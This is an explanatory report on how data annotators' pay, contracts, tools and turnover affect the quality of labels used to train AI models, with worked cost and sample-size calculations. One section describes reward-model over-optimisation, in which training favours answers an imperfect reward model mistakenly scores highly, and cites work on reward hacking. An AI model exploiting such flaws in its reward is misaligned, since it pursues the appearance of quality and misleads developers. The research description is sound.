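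Kern and colleagues trained separate models on each group's labels. The chance-corrected agreement scores for offensiveness (1 is perfect) show what training did to the differences:

| Comparison | Annotators' majority labels | Trained models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Among the four separate-screen versions | 0.70–0.74 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Single screen against each of the others | 0.63–0.66 | 0.68–0.75 |

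Models trained on the separate-screen labels agreed with one another much more than the annotators had, as one would expect if most of the annotators' disagreement was random. Much of the difference between the single-screen version and the others remained after training. The single-screen model was also slightly less accurate on a test set that combined all five groups' labels, at 77% compared with 79% to 80%. However, a difference in working methods doesn't always affect the trained model. For hateful tweets, the single-screen model agreed with the others about as well as they agreed with one another.

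Screen layout affects a whole team at once, as a deadline or a piece rate does. Fatigue may also have contributed. People who answered all the questions about one category before starting the other gave fewer positive labels in whichever category came second. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports a related drift, in which annotators became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as the task went on.

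Annotators who contradict themselves may also tend to rate higher or lower than others. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined a dataset in which 100 people had rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. They looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. In one extreme case, someone gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

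Choosing whose ratings to keep can change nearly a fifth of the labels. But the dataset has no answer key, so the new labels aren't necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

The lean may also arise because the scale has an upper limit. If a prompt deserves 95 out of 100, a careless rating can fall far below that but can't rise far above it. Random lapses would then lower the average, and hiring more people who were just as careless wouldn't raise it. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains everything, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. They found no personal traits that predicted inconsistency well, but they didn't compare working conditions.

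### Training too hard on an imperfect reward

Even error-free ratings don't produce a perfect reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised answers against them. The smaller models' scores for these answers kept rising, but the gold model's scores eventually began to fall. Optimisation was favouring answers that the smaller models mistakenly rated highly, a problem known as over-optimisation.

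For reinforcement learning, the gold score follows the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and α (alpha) and β (beta) depend on the reward model's size and data. The score peaks when log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, it peaks at d = 2.7 with a score of 1.36. With β = 0.4, the developer could train until d = 4.5 and reach 1.79.

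The gold model was right by definition, so over-optimisation can happen even when no rater is careless or exhausted. Better working conditions could reduce one source of error in the reward model, but they couldn't make up for too little data or too small a model.

Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes in a review of that work that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

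Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for when to stop training. The distance a developer can safely train, measured roughly as d², should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data allows only a little more training. Developers can also collect fresh ratings of the new model's answers and retrain the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. If the fresh ratings come from the same strained team, they will contain the same bias.

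### Replacing raters with models and automatic checks

If developers stopped using human ratings, raters' working conditions would no longer affect this part of training. Developers are already replacing some human ratings with models that rate one another's answers and automatic tests that can check whether code runs or a sum is right.

Imperfect AI judges can still compete with people. In figures that Gao, Alon and Metzler collected in 2023, AI preferences on the benchmark mentioned earlier were wrong 15% to 34% of the time, slightly less often than crowdworkers' preferences. Models have improved greatly since. *RLTHF* (2025) also describes an experiment in which a model's labels differed from 20% to 25% of the human labels in two well-known datasets. Researchers reversed all of those human labels, and chatbots trained on the altered data improved more than chatbots trained on the original,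 apparently because the reversals corrected more mistakes than they introduced.

AI judges also make systematic errors. Sprejer and colleagues cite research showing that a judge's verdict can change with the order of the answers or a small rewording of the instructions. Asking the same model again adds little, because 1,000 copies that make identical mistakes (an error correlation of ρ = 1) are no more informative than one.

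A model could also inherit raters' biases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point to Tülu 3, an open model whose preference training used ratings from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o had learned a bias from raters working under strain, it could have passed that bias on to Tülu 3, whose developers might never have dealt with those raters. Nobody has shown that this happened. But the possibility means that a developer can't assume that buying ratings from a model avoids the effects of poor conditions, and may find it harder to trace where a bias began.

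A more accurate model can replace a rater who stands in for the designers or provides evidence about a fact, but it can't so easily replace raters who are there to give the public a say. Coyne argues that raters can have that kind of authority only as a representative group, and only if the developer agrees to be guided by them. A model might predict how such a group would vote, but the public would still have no say in the decision.

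### Where human judgment still enters

In 2026, people still supply prompts, preferences and rubrics, and Ghafouri and colleagues expect human preferences to remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Automatic checks also depend on people, because someone has to decide what a program should do before a test can show whether it does.

People also review model-generated labels. Beck's thesis found that combining AI labels with checks by non-experts could greatly reduce the need for specialists, even for extracting emissions figures from company reports. The reviewers are then the last check on errors, and in the emissions experiment they let more errors through when correcting one took extra unpaid work.

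Automation reduces the number of human judgments but can increase the influence of each one. Suppose a developer adjusts an AI judge to match 1,000 human ratings, then uses it to label a million comparisons. A three-point bias in the ratings could reappear across the million labels. Those labels would look very consistent because they all came from the same judge.

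## Why the effect of working conditions is hard to measure

A buyer's records could show its best-paid annotators making the most mistakes even if higher pay made all of them more careful. Suppose two vendors are equally good. Each labels 95% of easy items and 70% of hard ones correctly, but the buyer sends them different work:

| | Easy items, out of 100 | Easy items correct | Hard items correct | Overall accuracy |
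|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 80 | 76 | 14 | 90% |
| Vendor B | 20 | 19 | 56 | 75% |

The totals make good pay look harmful if Vendor B pays more because hard items need experts, but make it look like a 15-point improvement if Vendor A pays more. The buyer can avoid this problem by sending both vendors the same items. Sorting finished work by difficulty is less reliable, because items are usually judged hard when annotators get them wrong, and bad conditions could also cause those errors.

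Different terms also attract different people. According to Beck's 2023 review, some crowdworkers lie to qualify for a task. In one experiment it describes, about twice as many people said they had an autistic child when the task was open only to such parents. A well-paid task for specialists may also attract people who pretend to be specialists, and their mistakes would make high pay seem less effective at improving data quality.

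Developers do some of the selecting themselves. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI companies collect data, Anthropic's researchers picked the most prolific Mechanical Turk workers for an early preference dataset without filtering for label quality. If those workers labeled hastily, an outsider couldn't tell whether their working conditions caused it or Anthropic had chosen people who were already hasty.

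### Conditions that change together

Better jobs tend to be better in several ways at once. Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, describe a year-long project at IBM to collect conversations for testing chatbots that look up passages before answering. Annotators questioned a chatbot, searched for better passages and corrected its replies. Seven worked for IBM and 40 for an outside company:

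| | IBM's annotators | Outside annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | By the hour | Per accepted conversation |
| Contact with the researchers | Direct messages and video calls | Through a company representative |
| Experience | 5 of 7 had at least five years | 16 of the 24 surveyed had under three |
| Time per conversation | 60–75 minutes | 30–45 minutes |
| Replies corrected per conversation | 7.0 | 3.0 |
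| Conversations accepted on review | 87% | 69% |

Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the gap to the closer feedback, but hourly pay or experience could explain it equally well. They acknowledge that paying per conversation encourages quantity.

An earlier pilot somewhat supports their explanation. The two groups' conversations were much more alike in the pilot. IBM's annotators averaged 1.5 corrected replies and the others 1.1, although their pay and experience presumably already differed. But the researchers hadn't yet explained how difficult the conversations should be, so experienced annotators had little chance to stand out.

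The acceptance rates may also be unreliable because IBM's annotators reviewed both groups' work, including their own. An automatic check for problems such as too few corrections had flagged 74% of the outside conversations the reviewers rejected, but also 60% of those they accepted.

### Mistakes that nobody counts

The 69% also leaves out much of the outside company's worst work, because the company's own checkers had already rejected 309 of 800 conversations. If IBM's reviewers had accepted 69% of the remaining 491 and those 309 had counted as failures, the rate would have been about 42%.

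Developers remove careless annotators as well as their work, which is sensible but can hide the effect of bad conditions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment preference dataset, reports that more than 350 annotators were removed after failing several checks. Suppose careful annotators are right 90% of the time and careless ones 60%, and bad conditions raise the share of careless annotators from 10% to 30%. Average accuracy falls from 87% to 81%. But if the vendor finds and replaces every careless annotator, the client gets 90% accuracy either way, and bad conditions only raise the vendor's checking and recruitment costs.

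To measure the effect of working conditions, researchers need all the labels, including those from people the vendor later dismissed. Readers of a published dataset may not know that anyone was dismissed. Klie and colleagues reviewed publications with human annotation and found that only 13% mentioned removing annotators.

Even a complete set of labels is hard to score accurately if the answer key contains errors. Suppose two groups answer yes-or-no questions with true accuracies of 90% and 80%, and a random fifth of the answers in the key are wrong. The better group scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, and the other scores 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. The measured gap is six points, although the real gap is ten. If the key instead follows a client's mistaken rule, the less accurate group could score higher.

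### What vendors and developers disclose

Vendors' records could solve several of these problems, but outsiders rarely see them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a published preference dataset typically contains the prompts, the answers and the raters' choices, often with times and sometimes with rater IDs. It usually leaves out workloads, breaks, the material each rater saw earlier and how the vendor assigned tasks. Developers may not have all this information either. In a statement quoted in *Decoding Alignment*, Anthropic describes its data work platforms as "responsible for engaging and managing data workers".

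Academic papers often omit the details needed to compare conditions. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract information about 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers gave the source of the annotators for 90.4% of tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7% and released guidelines for 34.1%. They often left out pay. A reporting checklist introduced in 2022 brought no substantial immediate improvement. (Silence about training doesn't prove that there was none.)

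Recent datasets and models show how much disclosure varies:

- *SAM 3* (2025), on a model that finds objects in images, describes weekly meetings with the vendor and a shared spreadsheet of difficult cases. On pay, it mentions only an hourly wage set by the vendor.
- *StarFlow* (2025), on turning sketches into workflows, reports that an unnamed vendor paid above "fair market wages".
- *AIMS.au* (2025), a dataset of companies' statements about modern slavery, had a contract requiring fair pay, but its creators only estimate that the annotators received it.
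- *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of AI agents that use computers, lists its annotators' countries and degrees. These details help show who did the work, but not on what terms.
- *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. It reports that Translated pays at least the local minimum wage, lets annotators appeal against bad ratings and limits sign-ups so that people spend less unpaid time looking for work.
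- *MRMR* (2025), a test of searching through text and images, gives a base rate of $7 an hour with a quality adjustment of about 10%. Each question took about ten minutes, and the researchers recommended no more than ten a day.

A researcher could compare *MRMR*'s figures with another project's, but "fair" is too vague for a useful comparison. Even if every dataset came with such figures, the datasets would still differ in their tasks and annotators.

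### What a five-minute experiment can show

Random assignment deals with many of these problems. If researchers randomly choose which annotators get better terms and have everyone label the same items, a large difference between the groups is unlikely to come from the people or the tasks. Much of the evidence comes from platforms such as Prolific because researchers can run these experiments cheaply there.

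Most platform experiments are very short. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, labelling took less than five minutes on average. That is enough time to test whether people understand a rule, but not to see what happens when they can't pay the rent, fall behind a rising quota or spend months looking at violent images. Laux and colleagues note that the effects could differ for people who annotate in-house or have permanent jobs.

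A short experiment could overstate or understate the lasting effect of working conditions. A raise might improve work for only a week, until people get used to it. Tight deadlines might do no harm for five minutes but exhaust people over a year.

Longer experiments are also hard to interpret because annotators leave. Suppose each group starts with 50 annotators who are right 90% of the time and 50 who are right 80% of the time, so both groups average 85%. If insecure contracts drive away half of the better annotators in one group, its average falls to 83.3%, even though nobody has become less careful. The insecure contracts would still have lowered data quality, but the remedy would be to keep good annotators rather than to make the remaining ones try harder. Researchers can separate the effect of departures from changes in individual accuracy by tracking each annotator's accuracy over time.

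### How many annotators a study needs

Annotators differ so much from one another that small effects are easy to miss. In Laux and colleagues' experiment, accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points. The number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²,

where s is the standard deviation and d is the true difference between the groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference, known as 80% power. For a difference of two points, n = 2 × 7.84 × (8.3 / 2)², or about 270.

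| True difference in accuracy | Annotators needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 1,080 |
| 2 points | 270 |
| 5 points | 44 |
| 10 points | 11 |

Laux and colleagues had about 153 people in each pay group. Before adjustment for other factors, such as the instructions people received, a study of that size has only about a 56% chance of detecting a true difference of two points. Many experiments on working conditions are even smaller, so a modest effect may exist even when they find no significant one.

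A vendor could manage with fewer annotators by adjusting for their earlier accuracy, which it already knows. If their earlier and later scores had a correlation of 0.8, the number needed would fall from 270 to about 97.

Assigning whole teams to each set of terms increases the number of annotators needed, because people on the same team tend to perform alike. With teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the number per group would rise from 270 to about 527, or 27 teams. A vendor might still prefer to assign whole teams, since annotators who learn that a teammate has better terms may work differently out of resentment.

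### Studies that would settle the disagreements

In the most direct test, a vendor would randomly assign half of its annotators to hourly pay and half to per-item pay for several months, with rates set so that both groups earned about the same on average. Both groups would draw work from the same queue and follow the same guidelines. Experts who didn't know which group had produced each label would check a random sample before and after the vendor's usual quality control.

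The two checks would address the main dispute about data quality. If hourly pay produced better labels at first but the difference disappeared after quality control, those who trust quality control would be right about the finished data. If the difference remained, critics of working conditions would have strong evidence that quality control isn't enough. The vendor could run the same test with secure contracts or longer deadlines instead of hourly pay.

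A vendor that already plans to improve conditions could introduce the changes team by team, in random order. Suppose the error rate falls from 12% to 9% among the first teams, and from 13% to 12% among teams still waiting. The waiting teams' conditions haven't changed, so their one-point improvement must have another cause, such as clearer guidelines. Better conditions therefore account for about two of the first teams' three points. This design is easier to defend to workers because every team eventually gets the improvements.

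Outside researchers could learn something from changes they don't control. When one country raises its minimum wage, they could compare a vendor's office there with its office in a neighbouring country, provided both label the same kind of data. But the vendor might raise quotas to recover the cost, and the comparison would then combine the effects of higher pay and more time pressure. Minimum wages also often exclude self-employed platform workers, so a change in platform fees may be more useful for studying them. If a platform takes a bigger cut of each payment, workers earn less for the same tasks, at least until buyers raise what they pay. Researchers could compare the quality of their work with that on a platform whose fees stayed the same, but some of the best workers might switch platforms.

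Some studies published in 2025 and 2026 come close to these designs. Rosenthal and colleagues followed real annotators for a year but didn't randomise their conditions. The 2025 experiment on emissions figures randomised a bonus, but only for a short online task. In September 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk still described controlled experiments on raters' conditions as future work.

To find out whether the differences affect a model, researchers would have to train the same model separately on each group's labels, as Kern and colleagues did with their screen layouts, and test the resulting models against labels from independent experts. They would also have to repeat the training several times on each dataset, because two runs on identical data can produce models whose scores differ by a point or two.

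## Whether ethical sourcing pays for itself in data quality

A vendor that ran these experiments might find that better conditions improved its labels, but it would still have to decide whether the improvement was worth the price. Better conditions pay for themselves if

E × L + R + T > C,

where E is the number of errors they remove from the finished data, L is what each error costs the buyer, R is the saving on checking and rework, T is the saving on recruiting and training replacements, and C is the cost of the better conditions. An improvement can make the data better and still fail this test. Another can have no effect on errors and pass, because it stops people from leaving.

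### The price of a correct label

The building-entrance experiment in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* gives part of the answer. Each annotator received £4.50 for labelling 100 photographs. With the vague standard, annotators labelled 74.9 correctly on average, so each correct label cost 6.0p. The full rules raised the average to 85.6 and cut the cost to 5.3p.

The accuracy bonus was much worse value. People who had the full rules and could earn another £3 were right 86.7% of the time, at a cost of up to 8.7p per correct label. People with the full rules but no bonus must have averaged about 84.5%, so the bonus added roughly two correct labels per 100. If 86% of people earned it, as their accuracy implies, each extra correct label cost about £1.20.

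These figures leave out the cost of writing the rules, which the researchers didn't measure. If a buyer spent £1,000 writing and testing them, it would take about 156,000 photographs before correct labels became cheaper than under the vague standard.

Annotators also took longer to apply the full rules, spending 2.95 seconds on each photograph compared with 2.56 under the vague standard. Because they received a flat fee, they were not paid for the extra 15% of time. If the researchers had paid by the hour at the same rate, the full rules would have cost £5.18 per 100 photographs, or 6.1p per correct label, which is no cheaper than the vague standard. The buyer would still have got about 11 more correct labels for an extra 68p.

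A buyer could instead keep the vague standard, collect three labels for each photograph and take the majority. This would cost £13.50 per 100 photographs, three times as much as single labels under the full rules, and would be slightly less accurate, at about 84% if errors were independent. In practice, accuracy would be about 81%, because people with the vague standard recognised only 60% of entrances with barriers, and a majority of three would raise that only to 65%.

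### When a mistake is expensive

The cheapest correct label isn't always the best purchase. This table adds the cost of the mistakes to the price of the labels, for 100 photographs, leaving out the cost of writing the rules and allowing for annotators' greater difficulty with barriers:

| | Price | Wrong labels | Total if a mistake costs 5p | Total if a mistake costs £5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague standard, one label | £4.50 | 25.1 | £5.76 | £130.00 |
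| Full rules, one label | £4.50 | 14.4 | £5.22 | £76.50 |
| Vague standard, three labels | £13.50 | 19.0 | £14.45 | £108.50 |
| Full rules, three labels | £13.50 | 7.6 | £13.88 | £51.50 |

If mistakes cost little, the buyer should collect one label under the full rules. Three labels are worth the money once a mistake costs more than about £1.30. The bonus becomes worthwhile at around £1.20 a mistake, so whether to pay it depends on what mistakes cost the project.

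A random mistake in a large training set may cost a developer almost nothing, while a mistake in a rubric can be very expensive. Mistakes can also harm people who neither produce nor buy the data. If a wrong label leads a wheelchair user to a flight of steps, she loses an afternoon and the developer may never hear about it. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore spend too little on accuracy.

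The experiment provides little evidence about raising low wages, because even the people without a bonus were well paid. They earned £4.50 for labelling that took an average of 4.68 minutes, which is nearly £58 an hour.

### Paying more than the job requires

Employers usually try to pay no more than they need to fill a job, but efficiency wage theory gives reasons why paying more might be profitable. Well-paid workers have more to lose if they are fired, and they may stay longer and become more skilled. A better wage may also attract better applicants.

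In 1982, the economist George Akerlof added another reason, known as gift exchange. Workers who see a generous wage as a gift may repay it with effort, even if they will never work for that employer again.

If nothing else changes, a raise covers its own cost when useful output per hour grows by at least the same percentage as pay. Better accuracy alone can rarely increase output that much. An annotator who is right 92% of the time can't produce 10% more correct labels just by being more careful, because she would have to be right 101% of the time. A 10% raise would have to pay for itself partly through faster work, lower turnover or fewer expensive mistakes.

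*When 3+1 > 4* (Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra, 2016), the oDesk experiment that Ho and colleagues cite, tested gift exchange on work that closely resembles annotation. The researchers hired data-entry workers to type out distorted words for four hours and told them there would be no further work. One group accepted the job at $3 an hour, another at $4, and a third at $3 before learning that they would get $4.

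People hired at $4 typed no more correct words than people hired at $3. People hired at $3 and then given a surprise raise to $4 typed 20% more than either group, and the effect lasted for the whole job. The share of their entries that were correct didn't change. Since their pay was a third higher, each correct entry cost about 11% more than it did from the people who stayed at $3.

The raise may have paid for itself among experienced workers who had previously earned less than the others. Their correct entries rose 54%, from 723 to 1,112, although the difference between them and those who had earned more could have been chance. Even $3 was about twice what the typical worker had earned before, so the experiment didn't test a raise from a bad rate to an ordinary one.

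Other experiments on gift exchange have given mixed results. Uri Gneezy and John List, in *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work* (2006), gave library data-entry workers an unexpected raise and saw considerably more effort in the first few hours, but the effect then faded. According to Gilchrist and colleagues, the temporary gain didn't justify the cost. Several later experiments with students found little or no effect. A surprise is also hard for a vendor to repeat, because workers who get one every month will soon expect it.

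### A raise for warehouse workers

Evidence for efficiency wages is stronger in longer jobs. Emanuel and Harrington (2026), in *The Payoffs of Higher Pay*, studied a large American company that introduced a minimum wage of $15 an hour across all its warehouses. About half already paid that much, and the others had to raise base pay by between $0.50 and $2. Comparing them showed what an extra dollar an hour, or 5.5%, did:

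| | Before | Change for each extra $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Workers leaving each month, per 100 | 8.4 | 4.1 fewer |
| Boxes moved per hour of work | 6.80 | 0.39 more |

Unexcused absences also fell by 18.6%, and about half of that drop came from the same workers becoming more reliable. The result for boxes is less certain than the one for departures, because when the researchers randomly shuffled the raises among warehouses, about 12% of the shuffles produced a gain as large as the real one. But another warehouse that had raised pay by $2 before the pandemic showed a similar pattern.

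With taxes and benefits, an extra dollar of pay cost the company $1.30. The extra boxes alone roughly covered this, since they were worth about $1.33 an hour at the company's existing labour cost per box. Lower turnover saved another 47 cents.

(An earlier draft also covered customer-service staff. According to a summary by the marketing firm SLT Creative, they handled 7% more calls a day for each extra dollar. The 2026 version leaves them out.)

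This warehouse work is somewhat like annotation, because the company found individual workers' quality hard to measure and didn't reward it. But moving more boxes doesn't mean that workers made fewer mistakes. Emanuel and Harrington left damaged goods, the closest warehouse equivalent of wrong labels, out of their calculation, and they weren't sure whether higher pay would increase or reduce the damage.

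Researchers found some evidence that higher pay improves quality in a staffing agency's records of 310,080 warehouse placements. In jobs that paid a dollar more, clients were 1.2 percentage points more likely to rate a worker "excellent". About half of this difference remained when the researchers compared the same person in different jobs, so better workers getting better-paid jobs does not explain all of it.

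Pay may also determine which workers stay. *Employee Responses to Compensation Changes* examines a sales call centre where a change in compensation cut affected workers' take-home pay by an average of 7%. The cut led many of the most productive staff to leave, while those who stayed worked about as well as before. A vendor that cut its rates and then checked only the remaining annotators' work could wrongly conclude that the cut had done no harm.

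### The cost of replacing people

The warehouse company's finance team estimated that each recruit cost $1,950 in training, drug tests, badges and administration. On that basis, replacing workers cost the company about 4% of what it spent on wages, taxes and benefits.

Turnover may usually cost much more. Ton (2023), who works with employers through the Good Jobs Institute, reports that most of the institute's client companies were spending the equivalent of 10% to 25% of their labour budget on it. Her figure includes the time newcomers take to reach normal productivity, which the finance team's estimate appears to leave out. Many of the executives she met had never calculated the full cost.

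A vendor that spends 15% of its labour budget on replacing people would save 7.5% of that budget by halving turnover. If a 5.5% raise halved departures, as it did in the warehouses, the vendor would save more than the raise cost, even if label quality did not improve. This depends on workers being expensive to replace. A platform that lets anyone start labelling after a ten-question test saves very little when someone stays.

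### Why a profitable improvement may not happen

Managers sometimes overlook a saving because it doesn't appear in their accounts. The warehouse company's finance team counted the money saved on recruitment, which covered only 36 cents of each dollar spent on the raise, and ignored the extra boxes. It therefore calculated that the raise lost 64 cents on the dollar, when the raise had actually paid for itself. A data vendor could make the same mistake by recording what it pays annotators but not the cost of having reviewers correct their work.

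Buyers also can't see data quality before they buy. Suppose careful vendors can produce a label for 9p and careless ones for 6p. Buyers would pay 10p for a careful label and 6.5p for a careless one, but they can't tell the vendors apart. If half the vendors are careful, buyers will offer about 8.25p, the average value. Careful vendors lose money at that price, so they either leave the market or cut their standards, and the price falls to 6.5p. Buyers and careful vendors would both have been better off trading careful labels at 9.5p.

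A paid trial batch reduces this problem, although a vendor can put its best people on the trial. A good reputation helps too, but a new vendor doesn't have one.

Depending on the contract, the cost and the benefit may also fall to different companies. If a buyer pays a fixed price per label, a vendor that spends more on training annotators bears the whole cost, while the buyer gets the better data. The vendor gains only if it saves on rework or turnover, wins more business, or has a contract that pays for accuracy.

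On open platforms, buyers can underpay without losing many workers. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) measured this on Mechanical Turk by combining earlier experiments with records of hundreds of thousands of batches of tasks. In one experiment, researchers offered the same task to three groups of 600 workers at three, four or five cents, and each group could see only its own rate. The numbers who accepted were 357, 351 and 371, so raising the pay by two-thirds attracted only 14 more people.

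Dube and colleagues estimated that a 10% change in pay changes the number of willing workers by about 1%. A buyer paying 1,000 workers $1 each would have to raise everyone's pay to $1.10 to attract another ten, which would add about $111 to the total. If buyers fully use their power to hold down pay, workers receive less than 20% of the value they produce.

This is partly because workers can't easily identify the better jobs. Tasks differ in how long they take, how enjoyable they are and how reliably the buyer pays, and the platform didn't let workers sort them by real hourly wage. A buyer who offers better terms may therefore attract few of the careful workers who would value them.

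The threat of losing a well-paid task may also motivate people less when they have few alternatives. In the warehouse study, higher pay raised productivity more where many other warehouses were hiring. Emanuel and Harrington suggest that people in such places can easily replace a lost job, but not necessarily with one that pays as well. People with fewer options already have reason to keep a badly paid job. If this also applies to annotators, the employers most able to underpay will gain the least from paying more.

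The Mechanical Turk data end in 2017 and cover small tasks. Doctors and lawyers who write rubrics in 2026 can return to their own professions, so buyers have to offer them much better pay, even if the buyers doubt that it improves quality.

### What vendors claim

Many vendors say that treating workers well gives clients better data. Their evidence usually either comes from a company that would profit from the conclusion or doesn't measure data quality.

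CloudFactory, which supplies managed teams of annotators, relies heavily on a 2019 study by the software company Hivemind. CloudFactory's *Crowd vs. Managed Team* says that Hivemind gave the same tasks to CloudFactory's workers and to anonymous workers on a leading crowdsourcing platform. CloudFactory has publicised the result, including in a sponsored VentureBeat article that says the managed team was more accurate and cheaper overall.

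CloudFactory's *3 hidden costs of crowdsourcing for data labeling* puts the difference in quality between a managed team and a crowd at "up to 25%". That is the best case, and it could mean a rise from 70% accuracy to either 87.5% or 95%, depending on whether the figure is relative or in percentage points. The comparison also can't show which condition mattered, because the managed team differed from the crowd in how it was recruited, supervised and paid.

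According to the same page, sending a task to several workers costs at least 200% more than getting it right the first time. This is expected, since three labels cost three times as much as one. A managed team is the better purchase only if one of its labels is as accurate as three crowd labels combined and costs less than those three together.

Vendors also disagree about what good conditions are. CloudFactory's *Tips for Scaling Quality AI Data Labeling* cites the Hivemind study to argue that payment per task can encourage people to sacrifice quality for speed. Pareto.AI's *Should You Pay Per Task or By Hour?* recommends paying experts per task because hourly pay does not reward speed. Pareto.AI bases this on a survey of experts' preferences and gives no accuracy figures. It accepts that hourly pay suits complex or changing work, which describes much of what experts now do.

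Defined.ai makes the most direct claim about wages. In *Crowd Workers Are an Integral Piece of the Ethical AI Puzzle*, it says that every task on its platform pays at least the local minimum wage and that well-paid workers are better suited to producing good results. It supports the claim about pay with a chart of its rates but offers no measurements to support the claim about results.

Sama, which trains and employs young people in Nairobi for digital work, has better evidence on whether its programmes help the people who join them. It sought out researchers to test the programmes, and in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) randomly assigned applicants to training, training with a job referral, or neither. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, the trial measured earnings,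 unemployment, happiness and financial security. A client who wants to know whether Sama's labels are more accurate would need another study.

Surge AI's experiment with rubrics measured whether training on the company's data improved a model, but not whether the experts' pay or security had made the data better.

### Cheap improvements and costly ones

Clear rules and pictures of difficult cases are the easiest improvements to justify on a large project, because a buyer pays for them once and uses them for every label. Prompt payment is also cheap. A vendor that borrows at 10% a year would spend about 0.1% of wages to pay people four days sooner. Early pay raised the Indian plate-makers' output by 6.9%, so a small fraction of that gain would cover the cost.

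Higher wages cost more, and the business case depends heavily on how low they are to begin with. Laux and colleagues point out that a raise of two-thirds for someone earning less than $2 an hour would cost little more than an extra dollar. Suppose a million labels take 20 seconds each, or about 5,560 hours, and that the raise removes errors from 1% of them after all the usual checks:

| Starting wage | Extra cost of a two-thirds raise | Cost per error prevented |
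|---|---|---|
| $2 an hour | $7,400 | $0.74 |
| $15 an hour | $55,600 | $5.56 |

The 1% is an assumption, because nobody has measured how such a raise affects the labels produced by people earning $2 an hour. If the raise had no effect on errors or turnover, it would add $7,400 to the cost.

Secure contracts are costly because the vendor has to pay people when a client pauses a project. If annotators have nothing to do for 10% of their paid time, each hour of actual work costs 11% more. At the replacement costs Ton reports, halving turnover would save between 5% and 12.5% of the labour budget, which would cover the extra cost only for vendors near the top of that range. Other vendors would also need a gain in accuracy, or a client willing to share the cost of pauses.

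Counselling and shorter hours with disturbing material are the hardest to justify in this way. They may reduce turnover, but the experiments with protective tools found no clear gain in accuracy, so a buyer has no reliable number for E. A developer who pays only for what passes the test may leave them out. This is one reason people who think annotators are owed protection don't want it to depend on a business case.
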